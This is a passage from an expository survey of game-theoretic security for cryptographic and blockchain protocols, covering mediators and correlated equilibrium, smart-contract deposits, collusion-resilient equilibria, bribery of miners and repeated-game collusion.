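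Deleting dominated strategies does little to test the punishment in Gordon and Katz's protocol. It removes strategies in which a party keeps sending shares after learning the secret or falsely tells the dealer that the protocol is over. Almost everything else survives, including strategies that reward cheating. In one surviving strategy, a party withholds a share in some round and from then on cooperates only if the other party also withheld in that round.

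However, a direct check shows that the threat of punishment is credible, which the notion Gordon and Katz used in their proof does not guarantee. Suppose one founder has withheld a share and both now plan to stay silent. If the victim sent another share, the cheat might learn the secret alone, and the victim would get 0 instead of 1. If the cheat already knows the secret, sending a share changes nothing. Silence is therefore a best response whatever the victim believes about whether the cheat already knows the secret. The cheat has no reason to send anything either, because the victim will not reply.

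Another weakness of the punishment is that both founders may want to call it off. If the cheat failed to learn the secret, each expects a payoff of 1 from silence and 6 from starting again. A cheat who had succeeded would have no reason to start again, so the victim might take the offer as evidence of failure. But if the parties expect forgiveness, they do better by cheating. At β = 1/2, a cheat learns the secret alone half the time and otherwise returns to a protocol worth 6, for an average payoff of 8. Sequential equilibrium does not rule out the punishment on these grounds, because it tests each party's decisions separately, not their possible joint agreements.

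### What a mediator adds

Some trusted intermediaries, called mediators, give each player private advice instead of holding a secret. The standard example of a mediator's value is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve ("Chicken") or keep going ("Dare"). The table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

| First driver | Second driver: Chicken | Second driver: Dare |
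|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver dares with probability 1/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, so neither driver gains by changing their own probability of daring.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the outcomes (Chicken, Chicken), (Chicken, Dare) and (Dare, Chicken) with equal probability, and privately tells each driver only that driver's own action. A driver who hears "Dare" knows the other has heard "Chicken", so daring gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver who hears "Chicken" knows the other is equally likely to have heard either word, so swerving gives an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each driver does best to follow the advice if the other does, and each one's expected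 payoff before hearing it is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name correlated equilibrium. Let $p(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the probability that the mediator draws action $a_i$ for player $i$ and actions $a_{-i}$ for the others. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator might advise and every alternative $a_i'$,

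$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's action independently. The advice has to be private, because if both drivers knew that the mediator had drawn (Chicken, Chicken), each would dare and hope for a payoff of 7.

### Drawing the advice with cryptography

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) how two players can do the mediator's job themselves. For the draw above, their method works roughly as follows.

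1. The first driver writes down the three pairs of actions in random order, encrypts each entry separately with a key that only that driver can open, and sends the list.
2. The second driver picks one pair at random. This driver disguises the encryption of the first entry, so that the first driver cannot recognise it, and adds a secret random number to the second entry. The encryption scheme allows both changes without opening the entries. The second driver sends the two altered entries back.
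3. The first driver decrypts the first entry, which is the first driver's own advice. The first driver also decrypts the second entry, which is still hidden by the random number, and sends the result to the second driver.
4. The second driver subtracts the random number and reads the second driver's own advice.

Two drivers can coordinate their moves without a trusted intermediary by using a cryptographic protocol. The first driver encrypts and shuffles a list of pairs of moves, and the second picks a pair without being able to read the list. The first driver cannot tell which pair was picked. Cryptographic proofs let each driver verify that the other followed the protocol. With such a protocol in place of the intermediary, any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game becomes a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

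The weak point is the third step, when the first driver already has its advice and the second does not. A first driver who has drawn "Chicken" expects a payoff of 4 from continuing. If it breaks off, the drivers have to play without advice and might fall back on the equilibrium in which each dares with probability 1/3. The first driver's expected payoff would then be 4.67, so it would do better by quitting.

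Dodis and colleagues prevent this by having the deserted player choose the action that keeps the quitter's best available payoff lowest, which economists call a min-max punishment. In Chicken, that action is daring, which leaves the quitter with at most 2. The threat happens to be credible here, because a quitter who expects the punisher to dare will swerve, and the punisher then gets 7, the highest payoff in the game.

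In some other games, punishing a party that quits the protocol also hurts the punisher. Suppose each driver could also ram the other car. Ramming gives the rammer −1 whatever the other driver does, and gives the other driver at most 0, so it is the harshest punishment. But if one driver quit the protocol, the other would get at least 0 by swerving and so would never ram. A driver who realises this can quit and ignore the threat. The protocol would still be a Nash equilibrium.

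The threat-free equilibrium of Gradwohl and colleagues rules out empty threats. Their protocol for replacing a mediator is a computational threat-free Nash equilibrium, but it applies only when the mediator's advice is drawn from a lottery over Nash equilibria and no other such lottery gives both players more.

Chicken shows how restrictive this is. The protocol does not cover a fair coin toss between the two equilibria in which one driver swerves, because the toss gives each driver 4.5, less than the 4.67 from randomising independently. It would cover a lottery between the independent equilibrium and one of the other two. It does not cover the mediator's draw worth 5 to each driver, because that draw gives the drivers 10 in total and no Nash equilibrium of Chicken gives them more than 9.33. The protocol therefore excludes the kind of advice players would most want a mediator for.

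Part of this restriction is unavoidable. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) proves that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. To deter quitting, a credible response must leave the quitter with less than its worst advice was worth. Chicken has such a response, because 2 is less than 4, but a game whose every equilibrium gives the quitter more than that advice may have none. The paper also shows that a protocol for interesting classes of correlated equilibria would yield oblivious transfer, a tool from which cryptographers can build any secure computation, so designers cannot expect a much simpler method to do the same job.

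### More players instead of cryptography

Economists instead let the players talk privately or publicly before the game, place no limit on their computing power, and use additional players to check what each one says. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that with four or more players, talk alone can reproduce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers, a restriction that hardly matters in practice.

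In Bárány's scheme, two players send each message to a third. A receiver who gets two different versions stops the conversation and reports that someone has cheated. The players then check the record, identify the cheater and impose a min-max punishment. This is a Nash equilibrium, but Elchanan Ben-Porath found two places where it is not sequentially rational. As in the cryptographic protocol, the punishers may not want to punish. The receiver may also have no reason to report the discrepancy, like the client in the file-storage protocol who prefers not to complain.

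Ben-Porath replaced the min-max punishment with an equilibrium of the original game that gives the cheater a lower payoff. In *Correlation without Mediation* (1998), he showed that players without a mediator can come as close as they like to a correlated equilibrium by playing a sequential equilibrium, if each player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs and the correlated equilibrium gives each player more than the worst of these. Chicken satisfies both conditions. Each driver gets 7, 4.67 or 2 in the three Nash equilibria, and the mediator's draw gives 5.

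This approach fails for correlated equilibria that give some player less than every Nash equilibrium does, because no credible punishment remains for that player. Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, has three players send each message to a fourth, who follows the majority. A single liar cannot change what the receiver does, so lying gains nothing and needs no punishment. The protocol requires at least five players.

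Gerardi illustrates how players can randomly generate advice that none of them knows in full. Suppose three players want to choose one of three outcomes at random and tell only the third player the action it should take.

1. The first player picks two random shuffles of the three outcomes, and the second player picks an outcome. The actual draw is whatever the first shuffle turns the second player's pick into.
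2. The first player combines the two shuffles into one and gives the combination to the second player, who applies it to the pick and sends the result to the third player.
3. The first player sends the third a table showing which action goes with each twice-shuffled outcome, and the third player looks up its action.

The first player does not know the pick, the second does not know the separate shuffles, and the third sees only a scrambled outcome and its own action. But the second player could spoil the draw by sending the wrong outcome, so Gerardi's full scheme sends everything three times.

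Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, reduced the number of players to four. The players run eleven versions of the conversation at the same time. In the main version, everyone talks to everyone. In each of six others, a different pair of players exchange no direct messages, and in each of the last four, a different player is silent. At the end, the players announce codes that reveal whether anyone tampered with a message. If no one tampered with the main version, they follow its advice. Otherwise they use an untampered version in which one pair exchanged no direct messages. If there is none, they work out who cheated and use the version in which that player was silent. The cheater still receives the same kind of advice and gains nothing, so this scheme also needs no punishment. The proof uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and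 Laclau and colleagues state that it extends to sequential equilibrium.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives a different proof for four or more players. In this proof, a player who receives an improper message believes that the sender misled only that player, and that all the others were truthful with one another. The others will then play their parts whatever this player does, so the player's best response is to play its own part too. The proof shows that trembles can always produce these off-path beliefs, called paranoid beliefs. With them, an equilibrium that was only Nash becomes sequential.

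Four is the minimum number of players, since with three, talk alone cannot replace some mediators, even if the protocol only has to be a Nash equilibrium. The minimum rises to five if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, because the other players cannot distinguish a player who keeps silent from one whose message is late.

The proof is elegant, but it shows how much can depend on beliefs that consistency allows and does not require. In a real network, a party that received a garbled message might reasonably suspect a fault affecting everyone, and would then have less reason to think the others were still following the plan.

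Ben-Porath also claimed in 2003 that three players are enough if a suitable punishment exists. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* reports a serious error in the proof of that claim. Ben-Porath repaired the proof in 2021, but only for four or more players. The table compares the results for complete information and prompt messages.

| Result | Players | Notion of equilibrium | Advice it can reproduce |
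|---|---|---|---|
| Dodis and colleagues | 2, with cryptography | Computational Nash | Any correlated equilibrium |
| Gradwohl and colleagues | 2, with cryptography | Computational threat-free Nash | Undominated lotteries over Nash equilibria |
| Bárány | 4 or more | Nash | Any correlated equilibrium |
| Ben-Porath, as repaired | 4 or more | Sequential | Correlated equilibria with a worse equilibrium available as punishment |
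| Gerardi | 5 or more | Sequential | Any correlated equilibrium |
| Laclau and colleagues | 4 | Perfect Bayesian, extending to sequential | Essentially any correlated equilibrium |
| *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* | 4 or more | Sequential | Any correlated equilibrium |

Two strangers arranging a sale or a loan cannot easily recruit two more players whose interests the designer knows. For such cases, Halpern and colleagues apply their computational version of sequential equilibrium to a cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator, but the impossibility result for two players still limits what any such protocol can achieve.

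### Deposits instead of private advice

*On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) presents a protocol in which a smart contract announces the whole draw to both players, and deposits give them a reason to follow it. The protocol gives up the privacy that makes the two-player problem hard.

1. The players agree on a draw, and each puts down a deposit.
2. The contract picks a pair of actions and publishes it.
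3. The players play the game, which may take place outside the blockchain.
4. Both players simultaneously tell the contract whether the other followed the advice. If a player reports a violation, the contract destroys the other's deposit. Otherwise it returns it.

The contract never observes the game, so it relies on what the players report. Each player's deposit equals their highest payoff anywhere in the game, minus their lowest payoff in the draw, plus 1. If the contract picks among the mediator's three outcomes in Chicken, the deposit is 7 − 2 + 1 = 6.

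If the contract announces (Chicken, Chicken), a driver who dares instead gets 7 from the game but loses the deposit, for a total of 1, compared with 6 for complying. If the contract announces that one driver should dare and the other swerve, the one told to swerve gets 2 by complying and −6 by daring. The one told to dare gets 7 by complying and 0 by swerving.

Nobody could gain more than 1 from disobeying any of these announcements, so a deposit slightly above 1 would be enough. The formula is deliberately conservative so that it works for any two-player game without checking each outcome separately. For a contract that always announces (Chicken, Chicken), it gives a deposit of 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. Hubáček and Yeo's example uses 10 for this case, which does not match their formula but also deters cheating.

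That last draw is worth 6 to each driver. No private mediator could match it, because no correlated equilibrium of Chicken gives both drivers more than 5.25. Deposits change the drivers' payoffs, whereas a mediator only gives them information.

The credibility of the threat depends on the players' reports. A player's report affects only the other player's deposit, so reporting honestly is never worse than lying. Hubáček and Yeo considered destroying both deposits after a complaint but rejected the idea, because a victim would lose its own deposit by complaining and so would keep quiet. Paying the confiscated deposit to the victim instead would let a player profit from a false complaint, which the contract cannot check.

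Destroying only the accused player's deposit avoids both problems, but the reporting player then gets the same payoff whatever they report, so the honest equilibrium depends on players choosing to tell the truth. Always reporting that the other player behaved well would be just as rational, and if both players expected that, the deposits would not deter misbehaviour.

Hubáček and Yeo prove that, in this protocol, following the published advice and reporting honestly is a subgame perfect equilibrium for any draw, even one that tells both drivers to crash. Subgame perfection is a sufficient test here because the only hidden moves are simultaneous, and both players see what happened in the game before they report.

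But two drivers who could talk would never crash on purpose. The second result therefore restricts the draw to Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. In Chicken, these are the mediator's three outcomes. For such draws, the equilibrium is also renegotiation-safe, which means that in any round, the players cannot publicly agree on a new plan for the rest of the protocol that benefits one of them without hurting the other, unless they would later want to change that plan too.

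The definition considers renegotiation only while both players have followed the protocol so far, so it does not cover a driver who cheats and then offers the victim a coin to confirm anyway. The cheater would avoid losing a deposit of 6, and the victim would end with 3 instead of 2. Daring against a driver who swerves gains only 1, so cheating is still unprofitable if the victim demands more than that. The proof also takes the draw as given and leaves out the bargaining over it, which would matter if one driver insisted on daring more often.

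The protocol needs a trusted source of random numbers, and it requires players to report at exactly the same time. Hubáček and Yeo suggest using a public service that publishes random numbers, such as the one run by the US standards agency NIST. To imitate simultaneous reporting, players can encrypt their reports in time-lock puzzles, which take a known minimum time to solve, so nobody can read the other's report before the deadline. A computational version of the equilibrium result then holds.

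Since each player controls the other's deposit at the end, either could demand money for an honest report. A plain threat doesn't work because the victim can't be sure that paying will save the deposit. But the extortioner can lock up a larger sum of its own in another smart contract, which it loses if it breaks its word. The victim can respond by threatening in the same way to delay the release of that sum. Hubáček and Yeo show that the victim wins this contest if it has at least as much money as the extortioner.

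The result assumes that the players start with nothing beyond their deposits, that the victim can identify the extortioner, and that a court can order repayment. The protocol is then safe from such extortion if and only if every outcome in the draw gives the two players equal payoffs. In Chicken, the only safe draw is the one that always announces (Chicken, Chicken).

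## What if parties collude, take bribes or sign other contracts?

A sequential equilibrium, like a Nash equilibrium, rules out only deviations by one party at a time, using moves in the game tree. Real parties can change their plans together or sign contracts that the analyst left out of the tree, as Dong and colleagues' two clouds do with the Colluder's contract.

### Deviations by groups

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced a stricter notion in 2006, the (k,t)-robust equilibrium. It allows for up to *k* rational parties who act together and up to *t* malicious ones who may do anything. Let $K$ be any group of at most $k$ parties and $T$ any separate group of at most $t$. The prescribed strategies $s^*$ are (k,t)-robust if, whatever strategies $s_K$ and $s_T$ the two groups might choose, no member of $K$ gains by the group's deviation:

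$$u_i(s_K^*, s_T, s_{-(K \cup T)}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_K, s_T, s_{-(K \cup T)}^*) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } K,$$

and the malicious parties cannot hurt anyone who follows the protocol:

$$u_j(s_T, s_{-T}^*) \;\ge\; u_j(s^*) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ outside } T.$$

A (1,0)-robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's contract is also (1,1)-robust, because each cloud does best by being honest whatever the other does, and an honest cloud earns 25 instead of 5 if the other cheats. It is not (2,0)-robust, because the two clouds each gain 10 by cheating together.

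Under the definition, a protocol fails if any member of a group gains by deviating together, even if another member loses. Rain (2025), in *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols*, argues that this is too strict. Suppose three parties get 1 each by following the protocol, and parties 1 and 3 could deviate together and get 3 and −2 respectively. Party 3 would refuse, and party 1 could not compensate it, since their total would fall from 2 to 1. If the deviation gave them 5 and −2 instead, their total would rise to 3, and both could gain by sharing it.

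Rain therefore compares the group's total payoff before and after the deviation, and calls strategies collusion resilient if no group smaller than the whole set of players can raise its total. Strong Nash equilibrium, an older notion, accepts a protocol if at least one member of any deviating group does not gain. This is too permissive, since it would allow the deviation that pays 5 and −2. Adding up payoffs makes sense when colluders can pay one another, as they usually can on a blockchain.

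### Paying members to betray a coalition

*STAKE* uses robust equilibrium to design a blockchain that resists double spending. A committee votes on each block of transactions. When message delays are unpredictable, more than two thirds of such a committee must normally be honest. *STAKE* needs just over one third to be honest, provided that fewer than a third are Byzantine and the rest are rational. For example, a committee of 100 could have 34 honest members, 33 Byzantine and 33 rational.

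The 66 members who are not honest could try to convince half of the honest members that one block won and the other half that a different block won. They could then spend the same coins in both versions of the ledger. But they would have to sign contradictory votes, and anyone who holds two such votes can prove the fraud. *STAKE* rewards rational members for supplying that proof.

1. The committee votes on a block. A rational member pretends to join the attack and collects contradictory votes from at least 34 members, including itself.
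2. All members send out encrypted messages containing either the agreed block or their evidence. Nobody can read the messages until the members release their keys, so the Byzantine members learn of a betrayal too late to pose as betrayers.
3. Honest members countersign any evidence that arrived in time. A betrayer needs 34 countersignatures from members whom the evidence does not accuse.
4. The protocol confiscates the attackers' stakes, meaning their deposits. It gives the betrayers their own stakes back and divides the rest equally among them. The betrayers then sit out the voting for a while.

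Let *s* be each member's stake and *ℓ* the rest of its money, which it could spend twice. Let *f* be the number of Byzantine attackers caught and *k* the number of rational members. Splitting the honest members requires two successful attempts to block messages, each with probability *p*. A betrayer earns at least *fs*/*k*. A member who stays loyal to the attack gains *ℓ* with probability *p*² but loses its stake. Betrayal is therefore better if

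$$\frac{f s}{k} > p^2 \ell - s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{s}{\ell} > \frac{k p^2}{f + k}.$$

For example, suppose each member has 10,000 dollars to spend and *p* is 0.1. With 33 Byzantine and 33 rational members, a loyal attacker expects 100 − *s* and a betrayer gets *s*, so the stake *s* must exceed 50 dollars. If the Byzantine members also hand over their gains as bribes, a loyal attacker expects 200 − *s* and the stake must exceed 100 dollars. With such bribes, the stake must in general exceed *p*² times the member's other money. With *p* = 0.001 and no bribes, *STAKE* calculates that a stake of 500 dollars is enough for someone who can spend a billion.

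These low figures depend on *p*, and the calculation is probably too favourable. It uses *p*², the probability that two attempts both succeed, but the same proof allows attackers three or more attempts when they try to create more than two versions of the ledger. With three attempts and *p* = 0.1, at least two succeed 2.8 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, so the stake would have to be almost three times as high. *STAKE* supports its assumption that such attacks rarely succeed by reporting no known successful double spending on Bitcoin since 2013, but that may also be because few people have tried.

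The proof also assumes that enough rational members betray, at least 17 of the 33 in this committee. Evidence from a lone betrayer might not reach enough honest members in time, and the betrayer could then lose its stake like any other attacker. The calculation shows that the rational members do better if they all betray than if they all collude, but not what one of them should do if it expects the others to collude.

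Every member must also stake enough relative to its other money, which is hard to enforce if people can keep money in accounts that aren't linked to them. *STAKE* therefore suggests using the protocol on regulated blockchains that check who their validators are.

*STAKE* uses robust equilibrium because the alternatives do not fit a committee with Byzantine members. No consensus protocol can be a strong Nash equilibrium, because a large enough coalition can always break it. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium considers only group deviations that the group's own members would stick to. It requires everyone to be rational, because the analyst cannot say what Byzantine members, whose payoffs are unknown, would stick to.

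### Contracts that remove moves

A player can use a smart contract to commit to acting against their later interest. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this by letting a player cut branches from the game tree before play begins. The player can remove any of their own moves, as long as they leave at least one at every decision point and remove the same moves at all points in an information set.

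In the market game, the incumbent's threat of a price war was empty. Suppose the incumbent can first deploy a contract that controls its response to entry.

| Incumbent's contract | What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The entrant enters and the incumbent shares | 40 | 50 |
| Rules out fighting | The entrant enters and the incumbent shares | 40 | 50 |
| Rules out sharing | The entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |

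The incumbent rules out sharing. The entrant would now lose 10 by entering, so it stays out. This outcome, which subgame perfection had eliminated in the original game, is subgame perfect in the larger one. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, after a 1934 model in which a leading firm commits first and the others respond.

Contracts on a public blockchain can also read one another. Suppose the entrant deploys its contract first, and the contract makes it enter if the incumbent rules out sharing. Ruling out sharing would then start a price war and leave the incumbent with 0, so the incumbent shares and the entrant gets 40. The result depends on who commits first, which the original game tree does not show.

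Cuts describe moves that a contract can make by itself, such as payments on the blockchain. A contract cannot stop its owner from shipping a faulty camera, but it can take a deposit if the owner ships one. A large enough deposit has almost the same effect as a cut. The Colluder's contract binds the clouds in this way.

Checking every possible contract is hard because the enlarged tree grows exponentially with the size of the original. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for games with two contracts and no hidden moves. They prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If moves are hidden, even a single contract makes the problem NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method.

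Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a game Stackelberg resilient if other contracts the players sign leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players commit in. They tested the escrow contracts of Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari and of Schwartzbach, and found that only Schwartzbach's is Stackelberg resilient.

In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's contract, the program itself checks a digital item. Suppose a file costs 500 and is worth 600 to the buyer, and each deposit is 60. A buyer who accepts the right file gains 100, while one who falsely rejects it loses the deposit and gains only 40. A buyer who rejects a wrong file gets their money back and gains nothing.

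The seller can commit to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to rejecting the right one. The buyer gets 40 by agreeing to the false complaint and 0 by refusing, so the buyer agrees. The seller gets the same price as in an honest sale, so only a seller who would hurt the buyer when it costs nothing has a reason to attack. In the simplified version that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse, a deposit above 100 would remove the threat. In the full version, where the parties can also submit meaningless data, the attack works with any deposit.

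Schwartzbach's contract relies on an arbiter who sometimes rules for the wrong side, so a seller who provokes a false complaint could lose money. Both escrow contracts are safe if only one party can make commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when all players can commit stays resilient when fewer can, so a designer only has to check the case where all players can.

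### A coalition that excludes the others

Blockchain users can also gain by shutting other users out. Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, study a group with enough voting power to run a blockchain alone. If the group ignores everyone else's messages, its members divide all the rewards for producing blocks. For example, if the group holds 80 per cent of the voting power, a member who holds 10 per cent of the total would receive 12.5 per cent of the rewards instead of 10.

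Yeo and Zhang prove that joining a coalition that deviates from the blockchain's rules can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium in a game that includes the offer to join. The members do not need bribes or private communication, because expecting the others to join is reason enough. A proof that following the rules is an equilibrium does not rule this out if its game tree has no coalition to join.

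The result assumes that everyone is rational, that block rewards are the only income, that no single member is too powerful, and that members cannot control the order in which they respond to the offer. It also assumes that nobody notices the censorship if the group excludes few enough users. If it excludes more, the blockchain's currency loses so much value that the attack is unprofitable. Honest users who refuse to join could also keep the group too small to succeed.

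### Putting a price on attacks

In 2013, Garay, Katz and colleagues proposed rational protocol design, which treats the colluding parties as a single attacker. In this two-player game, a designer chooses a protocol, then the attacker sees it and decides which parties to corrupt and what they should do. The attacker gains a set amount for each kind of breach, such as learning a secret or falsifying the result, and loses a set amount for each party it corrupts. The designer looks for the protocol whose best attack gains the attacker the least.

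For example, suppose falsifying a vote is worth 100, corrupting a party costs 30, and the attacker needs a majority. With five parties, the attacker corrupts three for 90 and profits. With seven, it would have to corrupt four for 120, so it does not attack. This method handles both bribery and collusion, and the designer does not have to guess how colluders would divide their gains.

The method requires the designer to know what a breach is worth to the attacker. Yeo and Zhang cite an argument that someone who has bet against a currency may profit from an attack that loses money on the blockchain itself. The method also assumes that uncorrupted parties follow the protocol, whereas a sequential equilibrium proof has to show that doing so is in their interest.

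### Checking protocols by computer

Rain's thesis presents CheckMate, a program that tests whether rational parties would follow a protocol. The analyst supplies a game tree and marks the honest path through it. CheckMate then checks three properties:

- Honest parties never lose money, whatever the others do.
- The honest behaviour is collusion resilient.
- The honest behaviour is subgame perfect, which the thesis calls practical.

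Payoffs can contain unknowns, such as a fee or a balance, and the program checks whether each property holds for all values that meet the analyst's conditions. If a property fails, the program can produce a counterexample or work out the weakest extra condition that would make the protocol secure.

The main test case is the Lightning Network, which lets people make Bitcoin payments without recording each one on the blockchain. Two users lock money in a shared account called a channel, pay each other by signing new divisions of it, and publish only the last one. If one user publishes an earlier division, the other can prove that it is outdated and take the whole balance, but has to pay a transaction fee to do so.

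That penalty can be an empty threat. Suppose the fee is 3, Alice's current balance is 1, and an old division gave her 2. If Alice publishes the old division, Bob loses 1 by ignoring it. If he proves the fraud, he gains her balance of 1 but pays the fee of 3, and loses 2 overall. So Bob ignores the fraud, and Alice gains 1. If both balances are large enough to cover the fee, and a few other conditions hold, closing the channel by agreement has all three properties.

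Payments can also pass through several channels, with each intermediary earning a fee. The parties lock the payment at each step and release it with a secret that travels back from the receiver. If there are three intermediaries, the first and last can collude to bypass the middle one and keep its fee. This is the wormhole attack, and checking one party at a time cannot reveal it. A receiver can also refuse to respond, which ties up everyone else's money for a while.

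The table gives Rain's results for three of the protocols.

| Protocol | Honest parties never lose | Collusion resilient | Subgame perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, closing a channel by agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lightning, closing a channel alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lightning, payment among three parties | No | No | No |
| Auction | No | No | Yes |

An honest party in the payment and auction games can lose only small things, such as the use of its money during a delay. Both games pass a weaker test that ignores such losses.

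The game for a payment among four parties has 144,342,306 points and did not fit into 200 gigabytes of storage, so CheckMate analysed 1,440 parts of it separately and kept only the results. It found the same failures as in the game with three parties.

CheckMate analyzes only games without hidden or random moves, so it doesn't need to model players' beliefs. This excludes games such as the Prisoner's contract, which has hidden moves.

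### The blockchain underneath

The miners or validators who choose which transactions a blockchain records have interests of their own. Most analyses of smart contracts nevertheless assume that a transaction will be recorded if someone pays the usual fee. To account for the interests of miners and validators, *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) connects separate games for the application, for the network that carries its transactions, and for the blockchain that orders them.

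The application game produces a set of transactions, each with a fee and a posting time, and the other games determine when the blockchain records them. In this framework, a protocol is secure if its participants cannot expect to earn more when it runs with the other layers and applications than when it runs alone. An analyst can replace the model of one layer without rebuilding the rest.

The main example is bribery around deadlines. Many contracts pay one party if it submits a claim in time and otherwise pay the other party. The second party can bribe miners to leave the claim out until the deadline passes. A miner who accepts gives up the claim's fee now for a chance to collect the bribe later.

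Avarikioti and colleagues assume that some miners always choose the transactions that pay them the most now. They estimate that such miners have 2 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power. They find that with a deadline of 144 blocks, or about a day, a claim is safe if the bribe is less than 36 times the claim's fee.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The probability that short-sighted miners produce none of the 144 blocks is 0.98¹⁴⁴, or about 5.4 per cent. If they produce none, even a miner with half of all computing power would have only a 50 per cent chance of producing the block that collects the bribe. Its overall chance is about 2.7 per cent, or one in 37, so the bribe would have to be about 37 times the fee.

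In the file-storage protocol, the operator would pay miners up to its deposit of 100 to keep the client's proof out. On a blockchain like Bitcoin with a one-day deadline, the client would need to offer a fee of about 2.80 to be safe. With a deposit of 10,000, the fee would have to be about 280. A larger deposit therefore makes cheating more costly but also bribery more attractive.

The risk also depends on whether miners know who will produce the next blocks. Nobody knows this in advance on Bitcoin, while Ethereum publishes a schedule. Avarikioti and colleagues give conditions under which contracts with deadlines are safer on blockchains where the next block producers are unknown. Their model lets miners leave out transactions but not withhold blocks or start a competing branch. An operator who could pay for such attacks might succeed with a smaller bribe than calculated.

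## Does the argument hold when the protocol is run again and again?

Many parties use the same protocol with each other repeatedly, so each can base its next move on what happened before. Repetition can keep parties honest without a deposit, but it can also let them collude without a contract or cheat slowly while a deposit runs down.

### What future business can enforce

To compare payoffs at different times, game theorists multiply a payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. The factor reflects impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. A payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is 20 if δ is 0.95.

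Suppose a regular customer of the camera seller cannot test a camera before paying but discovers any fault later, and the seller puts down no deposit. In a single sale, the seller ships a faulty camera and earns 500 instead of 100. But if the customer stops buying after one faulty camera, staying honest earns the seller a total of 100/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so the seller stays honest if δ is at least 0.8. The customer's threat to stop buying is credible, because a seller who expects no further orders would ship a faulty camera, so the customer is better off not buying.

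The two clouds in Dong and colleagues' protocol can use the same method against their client. Suppose they agree privately, without signing anything, to send the same wrong answer on every job, and to return to honesty for good if either betrays the other. Colluding earns each cloud 15 per job. Betrayal earns 25 once and 5 per job afterwards. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium if

$$\frac{15}{1-\delta} \ge 25 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \ge \tfrac12.$$

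The Prisoner's contract has a unique honest equilibrium when the clouds use it once. When they use it repeatedly, the threat of returning to that equilibrium sustains collusion. The Traitor's contract does not help, because reporting a partner who has signed nothing also earns 25. The client could announce exactly how many jobs it will offer, which makes honesty the best choice on every job by backward induction from the last. This fails if the clouds also expect to meet on other clients' jobs.

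Wang, Ren and Song find the same weakness in deposit schemes for two clouds, because the profits from collusion add up over many jobs. Their remedy also relies on future business. A contract updates a reputation certificate for each cloud, and clients use the certificates to decide whom to hire. A second, public contract lets a cloud report an invitation to collude before signing anything, so the reporter has no collusion deposit to lose. The certificates probably depend heavily on those reports, because a contract cannot distinguish two matching wrong answers from two correct ones.

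According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, sustaining behaviour that would not be an equilibrium in a single round requires patient players, enough information about past actions, and sequentially rational rewards and punishments. When all three conditions hold, a great many outcomes are usually possible, and results of this kind are called folk theorems. A protocol designer who proves that a single run has a unique equilibrium therefore learns little about a long series of runs.

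### When everyone sees the same evidence

Parties often see only imperfect evidence of what others did. In Wolitzky's example, two partners each choose to work or shirk in every period. Each gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets −1. Both then see whether the period's result was good or bad. Suppose a good result has probability 0.9 if both work and 0.5 if one shirks.

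If the partners respond to the first bad result by shirking forever, neither gains by shirking first as long as δ is at least 0.59. But bad results also happen when both work, so both eventually shirk forever even though neither cheated. The average payoff per period is 1.05 if δ is 0.9 and only 0.18 if δ is 0.99. The partners do better by forgiving most bad results. With δ at 0.9, they can use a public lottery to forgive 84 per cent of them and average 1.75. No equilibrium in which the partners always act alike does better, however patient they are.

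The partners can avoid this loss if they see a separate result for each person's work, with the same probabilities. A partner with a bad result can then pay the other 2.5. Shirking saves 1 in effort but raises the chance of having to pay by 0.4, which costs 1 on average, so nobody gains by shirking. The payments cancel out over time, and each partner averages the full 2. When the evidence identifies who failed, a protocol can move money from one party to another instead of punishing everyone, as it must when the evidence shows only a joint failure.

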